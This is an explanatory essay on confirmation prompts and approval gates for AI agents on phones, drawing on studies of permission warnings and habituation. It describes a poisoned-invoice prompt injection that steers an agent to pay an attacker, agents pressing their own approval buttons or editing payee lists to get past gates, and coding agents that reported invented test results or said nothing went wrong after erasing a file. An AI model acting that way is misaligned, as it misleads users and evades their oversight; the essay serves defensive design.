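The full classification has 10 general and 35 specific categories. Like Yan's, it covers an action's purpose and its effects on other people, but it adds reversibility, what happens if the action runs twice, and whether the user can tell that it worked. The extra detail makes labelling harder. The first two annotators of a recording agreed on its reversibility only 55.5% of the time, compared with 95.0% for the overall level of control. People seem to find it easier to say whether they want to be asked than to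 say how an action could be undone. If so, a designer should not base a rule on a single person's or model's judgement of reversibility.

Zhang and colleagues also asked language models to predict the level of control people wanted, and the best model was right 58.4% of the time. Those models date from 2024, so the figure is mostly of historical interest. It also can't be compared with Yan's 90.0%, because the models judged screen recordings rather than descriptions of tools. When the models were wrong, they were often too cautious. For example, one rated clearing an already empty calculator history as having a significant impact.

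### Hints from the tool's supplier

MCP lets suppliers label their own tools with four yes-or-no hints: whether the tool only reads data, whether its changes are destructive, whether repeating a call is safe, and whether it interacts with the outside world. A program might skip the prompt for a read-only tool and show a warning for a destructive one. If the supplier provides no hints, the default is to treat the tool as able to make destructive changes, unsafe to repeat and able to interact with the outside world.

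The standard also requires programs to treat hints as untrusted unless they come from a trusted server, because nothing ensures that a hint matches what the tool does. A supplier can mark a tool that deletes files as read-only. An honest supplier can also mislabel a tool, or change its code and forget to update the label. *Description-Code Inconsistency in Real-world MCP Servers* (2026) urges developers to disclose when a tool changes data, and advises programs to check tools before offering them to a model. Yan's classifier has a similar weakness, because it reads names and descriptions that the supplier wrote.

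Many tools carry no useful hint. Trofimov and Novikov collected the listings of 98,291 tools from servers in MCP's official registry. Of these, 74.0% had at least one hint, but a single publisher accounted for 45.0% of all the tools and had filled in every field. Only 12.9% had a meaningful destructive or non-destructive label, since the label does not apply to tools marked read-only, and 3.1% were labelled destructive. In a smaller sample described in *Mitigating Taint-Style Vulnerabilities in MCP Servers via Security-Aware Tool Descriptions* (2026), 325 of 1,856 tools had at least one of these annotations. Even an accurate hint cannot express much of what a gate would need, such as how to reverse an action or how to find out whether a payment went through.

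A gate can still safely add a prompt when a supplier's hint marks its own tool as destructive, because the supplier has little to gain by claiming this falsely. When the hint marks the tool as harmless, the gate should remove a prompt only if its operator has some other reason to trust the supplier.

*When Neither Side Confirms* (Yao, Yang and colleagues, 2026) examined 41 open-source programs and toolkits that connect models to MCP tools. By default, 32 have no approval step. The paper classed only one, the coding agent Codex CLI, as using hints to decide when to prompt, though the code editor VS Code also skips its usual prompt for tools marked read-only. The researchers paired destructive tools with the 25 finished applications in the group and found that in 60.7% of pairs, the tool could run without any enforced approval. They estimated that this figure would fall to 5.4% if every application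 prompted unless a tool's hints marked it as safe. The remaining pairs would involve destructive tools whose own hints marked them as safe.

The drawback would be many more prompts. Among tools that an automated search wrongly flagged as destructive, the share of pairs in which the user gets a prompt would rise from 32.5% to 82.6%. Yao and colleagues studied coding tools, chat applications and workflow software, and they counted pairs, not actual calls, so their figures show how much the default setting matters but not how often a phone user would see a prompt.

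### Eight calls for one errand

The table sorts eight calls that an agent might make while carrying out the plumber request. The user did not ask for the last two.

| Call | Rule | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Search the mailbox for the plumber's invoice | Allow | The task needs it, and it changes nothing |
| Open the email and the attached invoice | Allow | The task needs it, though everything in the email is untrusted from here on |
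| Look up the plumber in the contacts | Allow | It returns one entry and changes nothing |
| Pay 84 pounds to the account in the email | Ask | It moves money, may be hard to reverse, and uses an account number that somebody else supplied |
| Text "paid" to the plumber's saved number | Allow | The user specified the message and the recipient, and a mistake would do little harm |
| Text "paid" to a mobile number printed on the invoice | Ask | The number may not be his |
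| Forward the invoice to another address | Never | The task does not need it, and nobody can recall the private details once they are sent |
| Permanently delete the email | Never | The task does not need it, and the user would lose the record of what they paid |

If the plumber is in the contacts, the user sees only one prompt during the errand, for the payment. Google's guide would add a second prompt before the text is sent. That is safer if the agent picks the wrong contact, but it interrupts the user to approve a sentence they have practically dictated. Yan suggests a compromise for reversible actions, in which the agent announces what it is about to do and gives the user a short countdown to cancel.

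Blocking the forwarding and the deletion would protect the user better than asking about them, because participants in Yan's experiment approved many actions that nobody had requested. But the gate would also block requests the user does make, such as "Forward the plumber's invoice to my accountant," and the user would have to forward the email by hand or change the rule. A narrower rule could allow forwarding to the accountant's saved address. For deletion, the rule could forbid permanent removal but let the agent move an email to the bin, where the user can still find it.

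Android cannot currently enforce this table because its setting applies to a whole app rather than to individual functions. Either the apps themselves or the part of the agent's software outside the model would have to enforce it.

### Saved payees and spending limits

The payment rule can also be more precise. Suppose the user allows payments to saved payees up to a total of 100 pounds a day, and the gate asks about all other payments. The gate's decision then depends on the payment's arguments and on how much the agent has already spent that day.

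| Payment | Payee saved? | Total for the day | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 84 pounds to the account in the email | No | 84 pounds | Ask |
| 84 pounds to the plumber's saved account | Yes | 84 pounds | Allow |
| The same 84 pounds again, because no confirmation arrived | Yes | 168 pounds | Ask |
| 840 pounds, after the agent misreads the invoice | Yes | 840 pounds | Ask |
| 12 pounds for an older bill, after the 84 pounds | Yes | 96 pounds | Allow |

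With the plumber's account saved, the whole errand can run without a prompt. The list of saved accounts also helps against a poisoned or forged invoice, because an unfamiliar account number triggers a prompt even if the amount is small. Trofimov and Novikov give the example of an agent that pays an invoice, receives no acknowledgement and pays again. A limit on each payment would let both through, but a limit on the daily total would catch the second.

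Neither condition catches the 12-pound bill, which the user did not ask the agent to pay, because the payee is familiar and the amount is small. Spending limits control the size of a loss but are a poor guide to what the user wanted. In the script of Yan's experiment, for example, the airport ride that the user had requested cost 35 dollars, while the two unrequested purchases, travel insurance and a lounge pass, cost 12 and 25. A limit of 30 dollars on each purchase would have prompted the user only about the ride. Yan proposes rules based on recipient or amount to make advance decisions easier, but has not tested them.

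These rules can also fail if the agent can edit the lists and limits they rely on. If it can save a new payee, it can turn an unknown account into a trusted one and then pay it without a prompt. It could similarly add a contact before texting it, or raise the daily limit. Only the user should be able to make these changes, by hand.

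## What a confirmation prompt must say and guarantee

When a standing rule requires the user's approval for an action, the user has to decide from what the prompt shows. On Android Developers, Google advises confirming sensitive actions but leaves the wording of the prompt to each app's developer. Even a clear prompt gives little protection if the agent can change a payment after the user approves it, or can press the approval button itself.

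### Rewriting a poor prompt

Suppose the agent has found the plumber's invoice and called the bank app's payment function. The phone displays "Allow assistant to continue?" with the buttons "No" and "Yes". The user can't tell from this that money is about to move. *Blind Gods and Broken Screens* (Zou, Guo and colleagues, 2026), a security analysis of the Doubao phone assistant, describes a similar ambiguity in deceptive web pages, where a button marked "Continue" authorises a payment. Those pages mislead agents on purpose, but a vague prompt leaves a person equally uninformed.

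A better prompt for the same payment might be:

> **Pay £84.00 to a new account?**
>
> To: account ending 1937. You have never paid this account.
>
> Account number taken from: an email you received today
>
> From: your current account
>
> Details sent with the payment: your name and the reference "Invoice 212"
>
> You may not be able to get this money back.
>
> Your approval covers this payment only and expires in two minutes.
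>
> Buttons: **Don't pay** / **Pay £84.00**

The heading replaces "continue" with the action's effect, a payment, and gives the amount. The button repeats the amount for people who read only the button. If the bank charges a fee, the amount should include it, because the user is approving the total that leaves the account.

The recipient is harder to show well. "Pay the plumber" is easy to read, but it leaves out the account number, which is the only thing wrong with the payment if an attacker has altered the invoice. Few people know their plumber's account number, so it helps them more to learn that the number came from an email and that they have never paid it before. The bank can check the payment history in its own records. These facts give the user a reason to call the plumber on a phone number that did not come from the email. Neither fact proves fraud, since a genuine plumber's account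 is also new the first time the user pays it.

The "From" line shows which of the user's accounts will pay, which the request did not specify. The line about details sent with the payment matters little here, but for other actions it would be the main part of the prompt. If the agent were about to forward the invoice, the prompt should show who would receive it and that it contains the user's home address, both of which "Share document?" would leave out.

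The warning about getting the money back is deliberately cautious. Zhang and colleagues found that people often disagreed about how reversible an action on a phone was, so the wording should come from the bank's rules for that type of payment rather than a model's guess. The last line prevents the approval from becoming a general permission to pay.

Nobody has tested this wording on users, and it takes much longer to read than the original. Length matters because people pay less attention to a prompt the more often they see it. A designer could keep the heading and the warning about the new account at the top, and leave out where the account number came from when the payee is already saved.

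### Wording that hides the action

Much of the evidence on uninformative prompts comes from coding agents, which run commands on a programmer's computer. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (Zhong, Liao and colleagues, 2026) analysed 290 public reports of agents mishandling files, from February 2024 to March 2026. GitHub, where users report problems with software, supplied 205 of them, and the rest came from social media, forums, blogs and a public database of security flaws. Of the 290 reports, 158 described harm that had happened, 49 demonstrated an attack, and 83 described a weakness without demonstrated harm. The researchers labelled 100 reports by hand, had an agent label all 290, and reviewed its output.

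They found that problems with the user's review contributed to 105 of the reports. In 80, the agent's actions went through automatically, for example because the user had switched off the prompts to avoid answering hundreds of them in a session. In 31, the prompt gave the user too little information to decide. Six reports involved both problems.

The 31 reports describe real prompts and what resulted from them. They cannot be used to estimate a failure rate, because people post about disasters and rarely about prompts that worked. It is also unclear how many of these users would have refused if the prompt had been clearer.

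In one example, a user asked Codex CLI to replace the word "hello" in a single file. Codex asked the user to approve a short script that checked whether the file existed, changed the word and searched the file for the result. The user could also choose to approve the script and not be asked again about its editing command. The script's only effect was to change one word. This prompt had three faults.

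If a coding agent's confirmation prompt shows a command but not its effect, only someone who can read the command can tell what would change. Even short commands can be obscure. Zhong and colleagues cite a routine-looking prompt to run a setup script, where approval would let the script do anything written in it. On a phone, app functions make this problem easier to avoid, because "pay, 84 pounds, this account" is already close to plain language. Screen automation is more like the coding case. "Tap the button at the bottom right" may describe the agent's next step accurately, but the user can't tell from it that the tap would make a payment.

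The prompt also bundled several steps into one approval. This was harmless here because the extra steps only checked and searched the file. But if a prompt reads "Pay the plumber and clear out old invoices?", the user cannot approve the payment without also approving the deletions. Separate answers for each action would solve this, though the user would have more to read. Bundling makes more sense when the user would want all of the actions or none, such as paying an invoice and texting the plumber that it is paid, as long as the prompt shows both in full.

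The offer not to ask again was much broader than the case in front of the user, because its wording would also cover later uses of the same editing command on other files. A phone prompt that offers "Always allow payments" after an 84-pound payment has the same fault, since the user has considered only one amount and one payee. "Always allow up to 100 pounds a month to this account" is closer to what the user has just decided. Even that is dangerous on a first payment, because in the poisoned version the rule would make the attacker's account trusted. It would be safer to offer such a rule only after the user has already paid the account successfully, and to leave wider rules to the settings, where the user isn't under pressure to finish an errand.

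#### Summaries written by the agent

An agent could describe its own action in plain English, but the description would come from the same model whose judgement the user is supposed to check. An agent that has mistaken the attacker's account for the plumber's will write "Pay the plumber 84 pounds", repeating the mistake that the prompt should have exposed.

The file reports contain many examples of agents giving poor accounts of their work. In the incidents and attacks where Zhong and colleagues knew how the agent reacted, it carried on as if nothing had gone wrong in 68% of cases, acknowledged the harm and apologised in 21%, and gave a false account, such as invented test results, in 11%. One agent reported "No problems occurred" immediately after erasing a file. These percentages cover only cases where something had gone wrong or an attack had worked, so they do not measure how reliable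 agents' summaries are in general. They also concern accounts given after an action, but a summary written beforehand has the same weakness, and the user has even less to compare it with.

The agent's explanation can still be useful if the prompt shows it separately from the facts. The payment prompt could include a line such as "Assistant's reason: you asked me to pay the plumber's invoice" below the amount and account that the gate took from the call. The user could then notice if the reason did not match the payment.

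#### Reasons that persuade without informing

When an iPhone app asks for access to the user's photos or location, its developer can supply a sentence explaining why, known as a purpose string. Tan, Nguyen and colleagues (2014), in *The effect of developer-specified explanations for permission requests on smartphone user behavior*, found that people were more likely to approve a request that came with an explanation. Xu's course slides on the paper put the study's scale at about 700 smartphone users, 4,000 apps and 30 developers.

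An explanation that raises the approval rate does not necessarily improve decisions. It may help people recognise requests they have good reason to accept, such as a map app asking for their location, or it may simply make them more willing to agree. To tell these effects apart, a researcher would need to know which requests users should have refused.

Cao (2020) studied permission decisions on people's own Android phones, using an app that collected survey answers and recorded behaviour from 1,780 participants in 10 countries over 30 days. Participants denied requests with an explanation about half as often as requests without one, and were more than twice as likely to deny a request they had not expected. The analysis adjusted for other factors, but developers chose which requests to explain, so the explained requests may still have differed in ways the data did not capture. Not every later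 experiment has found a large effect from explanations, and people also consider whether the app plausibly needs the data.

All of this research concerns access to data, and users may react differently to an agent's payment or message. But the finding about unexpected requests suggests that a fluent reason can be dangerous, because it can remove the surprise that might have led a user to refuse, without making the action any safer. An agent may generate a new reason for every action, and an email containing injected instructions may supply one, for instance that the plumber has changed banks. A specific reason such as "Your email contains an invoice for 84 pounds" at least gives the user something to look up, while "Needed to complete your task" would fit almost any action.

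### Tying the approval to one action

A prompt is more reliable if its text comes from software that can detect what the agent is actually about to do. Zhong and colleagues built such a system for files, called YoloFS. Suppose an agent builds a program and a malicious component tries to read the user's secret login key during the build. A prompt about the build command would show nothing suspicious. YoloFS lets the build start, blocks the attempt to read the key, and asks the user about that file.

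A gate on a phone can do something similar with the arguments of a tool call. For the plumber's payment, the sequence would be:

1. The agent calls the payment function with the amount and the account number, and the gate holds the call.
2. The gate writes the prompt from those arguments. It adds facts from records that the agent cannot edit, such as whether the user has paid this account before.
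3. The gate stores the exact call with an expiry time and a nonce, which is a random number that it will accept only once.
4. The phone shows the prompt where the agent can neither change the text nor press the buttons.
5. If the user approves, the gate attaches the approval to the stored call.
6. The gate checks that the function and arguments are unchanged, that the approval has not expired, and that nobody has used the nonce before.
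7. The gate runs the stored call and marks the approval as used.

The gate should run its own stored copy of the call the user approved, because the agent may change the call if it has to write it again. For example, the agent could read another email between the user's tap and the payment, and adopt a new account number from it. If the amount, the account or any other argument changes, the gate should discard the approval and show a new prompt.

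This strictness can be annoying. A gate can safely ignore spaces in an account number, but if it ignores an entire field, the agent can change that field freely. Even a payment reference could be used by an agent following a planted instruction to send out private information. Some prices, such as taxi fares, change while the user is deciding. The prompt can then ask the user to approve a maximum, such as "up to 15 pounds", and the gate can accept any lower fare for the same journey.

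An expiry time prevents an old approval from taking effect after circumstances have changed. If the phone loses its connection and the user pays the plumber by hand, the agent should not pay him again an hour later. The nonce prevents a second payment with the same approval. If the bank does not reply, the gate should check whether the first payment went through before anyone tries again. The gate should also record a refusal for the rest of the errand, or the agent could keep submitting the same payment until the user gives in.

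The best place for the gate depends on who has the relevant facts. Software around the agent has the user's request and can identify the email the account number came from. The bank knows whether the account is new and can ensure that the payment it executes is the one the user approved. A prompt like the example above therefore needs information from both. If only the bank's app creates the prompt, it can show the amount and payee accurately, but it may not be able to show that the account number came from an email.

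Screen automation makes it harder to guarantee that a prompt is accurate and complete. The gate can read "Pay £84.00" from an image of the screen, but the page may change before the tap, or the account number may be on another screen. For payments, the agent should prepare everything and let the user press the final button, as Gemini did with the food order.

#### Keeping the agent away from the button

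An agent that can operate the whole screen, for instance through Android's accessibility service, may be able to approve its own request. The phone has to prevent the agent from pressing the approval button, as Android does with its own permission dialogs during screen automation.

YoloFS applies this principle to changes in files. It keeps the agent's changes separate from the user's real files until the user decides whether to accept them, and the agent cannot make that decision. Zhong and colleagues tested the system on 11 tasks with hidden harmful side effects. In eight, the agent noticed the damage and undid it. In the other three, the agent took the changes to be part of its goal, but the user could still reject them. On 112 routine tasks, agents succeeded 99% of the time, as often as they did without the system, and needed less input from the user.

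Phones can hold back some actions in the same way. An agent can leave a message as a draft or fill a shopping cart, and the user can then review the result instead of approving each step. This works only until the action takes effect outside the phone. Once the plumber has received the text or the bank has moved the money, the phone cannot discard the change.

### Showing that a person approved

The bank may be unable to see how the prompt appeared on the phone, but it can ask for stronger evidence than the app's report that somebody tapped "Pay".

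One option is to link the user's fingerprint, face or passcode to the transaction. Android has a standard dialog for biometric checks, and Android Developers' *BiometricPrompt* explains that an app can tie the check to a cryptographic object. For the plumber's payment, the bank would send the app the amount, the account and a nonce. After the user authenticates, the phone would sign those details with a secret key, and the bank would verify the signature. If anyone changed 84 pounds to 840 after signing, the signature would no longer match.

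However, the app supplies the dialog's title and subtitle, according to the Android Developers reference. A faulty or malicious app could therefore display 84 pounds while asking the phone to sign a payment of 840. The bank would receive a valid signature from the customer's phone for an amount the customer never saw. A developer can also require an explicit confirmation. This is useful with face recognition, because looking at the phone should not be enough to approve a payment.

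#### Android Protected Confirmation

Android Protected Confirmation is designed to ensure that the phone signs the same text the user sees. According to the Android Open Source Project's *Protected Confirmation*, a protected part of the phone's hardware displays the text and records the user's approval. The approval remains reliable even if an attacker has taken over Android, including its kernel, the core of the operating system.

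The app first creates a key that can sign only what the user has confirmed on this display, and registers it with the bank. A certificate from the phone lets the bank check that the key has this restriction. For each payment, the app gets a nonce from the bank and has the phone show a short statement. The example prompt in Android Developers' *Android Protected Confirmation* asks whether to send 500 dollars to Jordan. If the user agrees, the phone signs the displayed text and the nonce with the key. The bank checks the signature, the text and the nonce before it moves any money.

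The app can attach data that the user does not see, and Google warns that the bank must never assume this data matches the statement on screen. If the statement reads "Pay 84 pounds to account 1937" and the hidden data contains another account, the user has approved only the payment to account 1937. If the statement omits the account number, the bank has no proof of which payee the user approved, however secure the display.

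Android Open Source Project's *Protected Confirmation implementation* also sets rules for phone makers on how people read and respond to the prompt. The phone must show the full statement and cancel the transaction if the text does not fit on the screen. The buttons must stay inactive for at least one second to give the user time to react to an unexpected prompt. Notifications may not cover the prompt, and screen-sharing software may not display it or press its buttons. These rules would be sensible for an ordinary agent prompt too, but without the special hardware they would not withstand an attacker who controlled the operating system.

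Few phones ever offered this protection. Android Developers Blog (2018) introduced it as an optional feature of Android 9, first available on the Pixel 3 and 3 XL, and suggested that it could help people safely control medical devices such as insulin pumps. Ciudad's *Google baraja retirar una protección de Android para las transacciones* (2024) reported in January that it had barely spread beyond Google's own phones and that Google was considering removing it. The explanation in OmniROM's *Deprecate uses of Android Protected Confirmation*, a copy of a change to Android's code, is that phone makers found the feature expensive to maintain and few app developers used it. The same document recommends keys tied to authentication as a partial replacement but acknowledges that they are less secure.

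Google then undid that change. OmniROM's *Revert "Deprecate uses of Android Protected Confirmation"* gives the reason as "fix inadvertent partial deprecation", which leaves unclear whether Google wanted to keep the feature or retire it properly later. Android Developers' *ConfirmationPrompt*, last updated in February 2026, still documents the feature and does not mark it as deprecated. An app must check whether the phone supports it, and even on a supported phone it may be unavailable while an accessibility service is running. That could exclude blind customers who use a screen reader and anyone whose agent relies on such a service, so a bank cannot make the feature the only way to approve a payment.

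#### Apple's secure intent

Apple's *Secure intent and connections to the Secure Enclave* describes a wired link from a physical button to the Secure Enclave, a separate security processor. A user with Face ID double-presses the side button to confirm. Apple designed the link so that even software with full control of the operating system cannot fake the press. On devices with Touch ID, a fingerprint scan serves the same purpose. Every iPhone since the iPhone X has the link.

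Apple lists Apple Pay transactions as a use of secure intent. If the plumber accepts Apple Pay, an agent can prepare the payment but cannot complete it without a person at the phone. A bank transfer has this protection only if it also includes a step that requires the button.

| Evidence of approval | What it shows | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Tap on an ordinary dialog | Something pressed the button | Whether it was a person, and whether the text matched the action |
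| Authentication tied to a key | Somebody passed the phone's check, and its key signed these details | Whether they saw the same details |
| Android Protected Confirmation | Somebody saw this exact text and approved it | Who it was, and whether the text was true |
| Apple's secure intent | Somebody physically confirmed at the device | Whether they understood what they were confirming |

None of these methods would reveal that the account number in the poisoned invoice belongs to the attacker. Protected Confirmation would also give the bank strong evidence that its customer had approved the fraudulent payment. The bank might then argue that the customer should bear the loss, although the customer had no way of knowing whose account it was. The secure display can help only if the text it shows includes a warning that the account is new.

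#### When the screen or the lock fails

Without a protected display, other software can cover or imitate a genuine screen. Zou and colleagues point out that phones lack a trusted interface to protect agents from this. In July 2026, ETV Bharat's *Android Bug Allowed Gemini To Let Anyone Send Messages* reported a flaw in Android 16 that let anyone holding a locked phone send text and WhatsApp messages through Gemini without the PIN.

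Google told The Register, a technology news site, that it had implemented a fix and would fully deploy it that week. It also confirmed that the flaw was not specific to Pixel phones, according to SC Media's *Android lock screen vulnerability allows Gemini to send messages without PIN*. Gemini also has a setting that deliberately allows calls and texts from a locked phone. Google's *How your Gemini mobile app can help when your phone is locked* explains how to turn it off. With the setting on, Gemini can send a text without any evidence that the phone's owner asked for it.

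## How repeated prompts lose their effect

Someone who reads an agent's first payment prompt carefully may approve the fortieth without checking the amount. One cause is habituation, in which people pay less attention to a prompt the more often they see it. Most of the evidence predates phone agents and comes from permission requests on phones and security warnings on computers.

Vance, Jenkins and colleagues (2018), in *Tuning Out Security Warnings*, explain habituation with a psychological theory from 1970. When people first see a warning, they form a mental model of it. When a similar warning appears later, they unconsciously compare it with the model. If the two match, they rely on memory and pay less attention to the screen. A warning that looks different brings their attention back. The model also fades with time, so people notice a warning more after a break.

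This puts the plumber's payment at risk because a prompt to pay the attacker's account differs from one to pay the plumber's by only a few digits, and a user who recognises the layout may never look at them.

Habituation can also spread from one prompt to others that resemble it. Vance and colleagues summarise two older laboratory studies that point to this, though they did not test it themselves. In a 2009 study, people remembered how they had answered earlier browser warnings and gave the same answer to new ones, even when the risk was different. In a 2012 study, 81% of participants ignored a warning about a download, and 56% of them later said they did so because they saw warnings every day. Android users receive nearly 26 notifications a day on average, according to an analysis of 40,191 people that Vance and colleagues cite. If an agent's payment prompt looks like the phone's other pop-ups,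 the user may already be habituated to it the first time it appears.

### Fatigue, confusion and reasoned approval

People also approve prompts they shouldn't for reasons other than habituation. A tired person pays less attention to everything, including new prompts, but recovers with rest. Someone who doesn't understand a prompt can read every word and still make a bad decision, so clearer wording would help them more than a brighter colour.

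Some users approve prompts without checking because they think checking is not worth the time. Suppose one prompt in 1,000 is harmful and a proper check takes 20 seconds. A user would then spend about five and a half hours checking prompts to stop one harmful action. That would be a poor use of time to prevent a mistaken payment of £8, but many people would do it to save £840. Removing harmless prompts makes checking more worthwhile because a larger share of the remaining prompts are harmful. Making prompts more noticeable does not have this effect.

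Researchers can partly separate habituation from a deliberate decision to stop checking by changing how a prompt looks while keeping its content and risk the same. Habituated users should start to look again, whereas users who have decided that checking is a waste of time should keep approving. In practice the two causes often occur together. A user may sensibly decide to trust routine payments, stop looking at the prompts, and then miss an unusual payment.

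### Permission requests on Android

Early versions of Android showed users an app's permissions when they installed it. The user could accept the whole list or cancel the installation. Google chose this timing because it expected people who saw too many prompts to start saying OK to all of them.

Felt, Ha and colleagues (2012), in *Android Permissions*, studied whether people read the permissions listed when they install an app, when Android 2.2 was in use. They surveyed 308 Android users online and watched 25 others install a coupon app on their own phones. In the survey, 17.5% said they had looked at the permissions the last time they installed an app. In the observed group, the researchers asked each person what had been on the permissions page after they had passed it. Of the 24 people counted, 4 had looked at the permissions, 10 had not looked but knew that the page listed them, and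 10 did not know this.

Habituation only partly explains why users ignored permissions. Participants who had never noticed the permissions could not have lost interest from reading them repeatedly. But three of the participants who knew about the permission lists said they used to read them and had stopped. One woman had gradually stopped worrying about location requests because so many of her apps made them. About 90% of apps showed at least one permission warning, so users had many chances to get used to them.

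Many users also misunderstood the lists. Only 8 of 302 survey respondents correctly answered all three questions about what permissions allowed. One permission, listed under the heading "Services that cost you money", let an app make phone calls. Almost as many people thought it let the app charge their credit card as chose the right answer. Still, five of the 25 people in the observed group could describe a time when they had cancelled an installation over permissions.

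Since Android 6, apps have had to ask for the riskier permissions while they are running, which gives users more context. *Can Systems Explain Permissions Better* combined the permission settings of 4,636 Android users with 20 interviews and surveys of 1,559 people, and found that several misunderstandings of the newer system were still common.

#### How many prompts would be needed

Before Android made this change, Wijesekera, Baokar and colleagues (2015), in *Android Permissions Remystified*, measured how often apps would have to ask. They gave 36 people phones with a modified version of Android 4.1.1 for a week and recorded every use of a permission. They focused on 12 permissions for which earlier researchers had recommended prompts at the time of use, including reading the user's location and reading or sending texts. Apps actually obtained the data or sent a message 5,111 times a day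 per person, or about 213 times an hour.

Nobody could answer that many prompts. But location accounted for about nine-tenths of the total, and apps sent only about eight texts a day per person, so asking before every message is much more practical than asking every time software reads data, provided an agent does not send far more messages than its owner would.

At the end of the week, participants looked at screenshots from moments when an app had used one of the 12 permissions. They said they would have blocked 149 of 423 requests, or 35%, and 30 of the 36 participants wanted to block at least one. In 79 of the 149 cases, they thought the app did not need the access. They had time to consider these answers, and might have tapped "Allow" if a prompt had interrupted a game.

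#### What people did with real prompts

Cao, Xia and colleagues (2021), in *A Large Scale Study of User Behavior, Expectations and Engagement*, recorded the real decisions of 1,719 people using Android 6 to 10. Participants refused 16.7% of 36,152 permission requests, including 30% of those for the microphone but only 12% of those for storage.

The reasons people gave suggest that many of these approvals were deliberate. The most common was wanting a feature that needed the permission (37%), followed by believing the app would not work otherwise (25%) and trusting the developer (23%). Fewer people said they just wanted the prompt to go away. But people who tap "Allow" by reflex may not realise it, or may give a more respectable reason in a survey. Another 2,207 people left the study early, and they may have been less patient with prompts than those who stayed.

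These participants also had little chance to get used to the prompts. Android remembers most answers, so each person made only about 21 decisions in 30 days. An agent that asks about every message and purchase could exceed that number in a day. The study therefore shows how people respond to occasional prompts but gives little evidence about frequent ones.

Android has since added more ways to grant permissions temporarily. Android 10 let users share their location only while using an app, and two-thirds of the location grants the study recorded on that version were limited in this way. Android 11 added one-time grants. In 24% of the cases where participants approved a request, they said they would have preferred a temporary grant. One-time grants give users more control, but they also lead to more prompts because the app has to ask again.

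### Experiments on repetition

In *How Polymorphic Warnings Reduce Habituation in the Brain* (2015), Anderson, Kirwan and colleagues repeatedly showed people the same security warnings in a brain scanner. Activity in visual processing areas dropped sharply the second time they saw a warning and kept falling with further repetition. EEJournal's *MRIs show our brains shutting down when we see security prompts* (2015) describes a large overall drop after 13 viewings. The researchers also designed a "polymorphic" warning, which changes its appearance each time. People's responses to it declined much less, both in the scanner and in a separate experiment that tracked their mouse movements.

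Someone who recognises a familiar warning may reach the right answer with less effort, so lower brain activity does not necessarily lead to worse decisions. Vance and colleagues therefore ran two experiments, one on attention and one on behaviour.

In the first study, 15 people lay in a scanner on five consecutive days while the researchers tracked their eyes. Each day they saw 260 images of warnings and ordinary software. Some of the software images were new each day, so the researchers could distinguish habituation from tiredness. Attention to the warnings fell within each session and over the week. It partly recovered overnight, but not enough to make up for the decline, and by the fifth day the scans showed no significant recovery. Participants' eyes rested on an average of 9.1 points per image on the first day and 7.35 on the last.

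The second experiment took place on phones and lasted three weeks. The researchers analysed data from 102 students, who believed they were helping with a study of how people rank apps. Each weekday, the students chose three of ten apps from an online store, installed them on their own Android phones and ranked them. The store listed each app's permissions before the download. The researchers told students to reject any app that requested permission to charge their credit card, delete their photos, record through the microphone at any time or sell their browsing data. They also warned students that they could lose their course credit if they reviewed too many dangerous apps. Every student passed a quiz on the four permissions.

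The students saw an average of 4.74 permission warnings each weekday, and about a third of the warnings included a forbidden permission. The 55 students who always saw the same design rejected 87% of the forbidden apps at the start and 55% at the end. The other 47 saw a design that kept changing, and their rejection rate fell from 87% to 76%.

| Design of the warning | Students | Forbidden apps rejected at the start | Forbidden apps rejected after three weeks | Fall in the odds of rejection per extra warning |
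|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always the same | 55 | 87% | 55% | about 2.7% |
| Changing | 47 | 87% | 76% | about 1.2% |

The last column comes from the statistical model that Vance and colleagues fitted to the results. The odds are the chance that a student rejects a forbidden app divided by the chance that the student installs it. A 2.7% fall in these odds is too small to notice after one warning, but each student saw about 70. Over 70 warnings, starting odds of 6.7 to 1 fall to about even (50%), which is close to the 55% that the researchers observed.

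Both groups knew the rules and had the same reasons to follow them, so the 21-point gap between them at the end is good evidence that a warning's appearance matters. The 11-point fall in the group with changing warnings is harder to interpret. None of the apps harmed anyone, and Vance and colleagues acknowledge that students may have concluded that the warnings were false alarms. Rejecting an app also meant finding another one, which students may have become less willing to do as the weeks passed.

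The amount of repetition was realistic, since a person who gives a phone agent five errands a day, with one prompt each, would see about as many prompts as these students did. But the decline might be faster or slower with real money at stake. The students' task was also easier in one respect, because they only had to recognise four phrases they had memorised, whereas few people know their plumber's account number.

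Overlapping teams at Brigham Young University ran the imaging studies and the phone experiment, whose participants were students with an average age of 22. If another research group repeated the phone experiment with older people and current run-time prompts, the size of the effect would be much more certain.

### Warnings that people still follow

Some warnings remain effective despite repetition. In 2013, Akhawe and Felt studied more than 25 million warnings in Chrome and Firefox. People continued past about a tenth of Firefox's malware and phishing warnings and about a quarter of Chrome's. They continued past a third of Firefox's warnings about websites' security certificates and 70% of Chrome's.

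The difference between the browsers on certificate warnings suggests that design has a large effect. Firefox made people take more steps before they could continue. But it could also remember an exception for a particular site, so its users may have seen the same warning less often. The browsers may also attract different kinds of users. The difference between malware and certificate warnings probably arises because certificate warnings often appear on harmless sites, so people learn to expect false alarms.

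Making a warning more alarming is not enough to make people heed it. Vance and colleagues describe a 2007 experiment with an online banking task in which most participants kept ignoring increasingly severe warnings. In a 2011 laboratory study, people followed several designs of certificate warning equally badly. These studies were much smaller than the browser study and took place in artificial settings, where participants may have assumed that the researchers would protect them. They still suggest that designers should test a new warning on users before relying on it.

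### Remedies

#### Changing the appearance

The three-week experiment provides the best evidence for any remedy on phones. The researchers made 16 versions of the warning, half of them animated, and moved each student to a new set of four every four days. The benefit lasted until the experiment ended, although students in this group were also becoming less careful. Nobody knows whether it would last for months or what would happen once a user had seen every version many times.

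Such changes can also irritate people. Anderson told BYU News that the difficulty is keeping people's attention without annoying them. With agents, a prompt that looks different each time may also make users less suspicious of a fake one, because they recognise a genuine system prompt partly by its familiar appearance. A designer could keep the frame and buttons the same and change only how the prompt shows the important information, for instance by highlighting the account number when the payee is new. None of the studies described here tested this more limited version.

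#### Making people use the key text

Another approach is to make the user do something with the important part of the prompt before the approval button works. In a 2013 online experiment by Bravo-Lillo and colleagues, participants answered the same dialog box many times in quick succession before its text changed. Vance and colleagues report that only 14% noticed the change immediately. Bravo-Lillo and colleagues also tested designs that temporarily blocked the risky choice and drew attention to the key text. People who saw these designs were two to three times as likely to make an informed decision as those who saw the ordinary dialog.

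This is a large improvement, but the experiment measured it within a single session, and people can learn to do the extra step mechanically too. The step also adds time to every prompt. Typing the last four digits of an account number is reasonable before the first payment to a new payee, but few people would put up with it before every text message.

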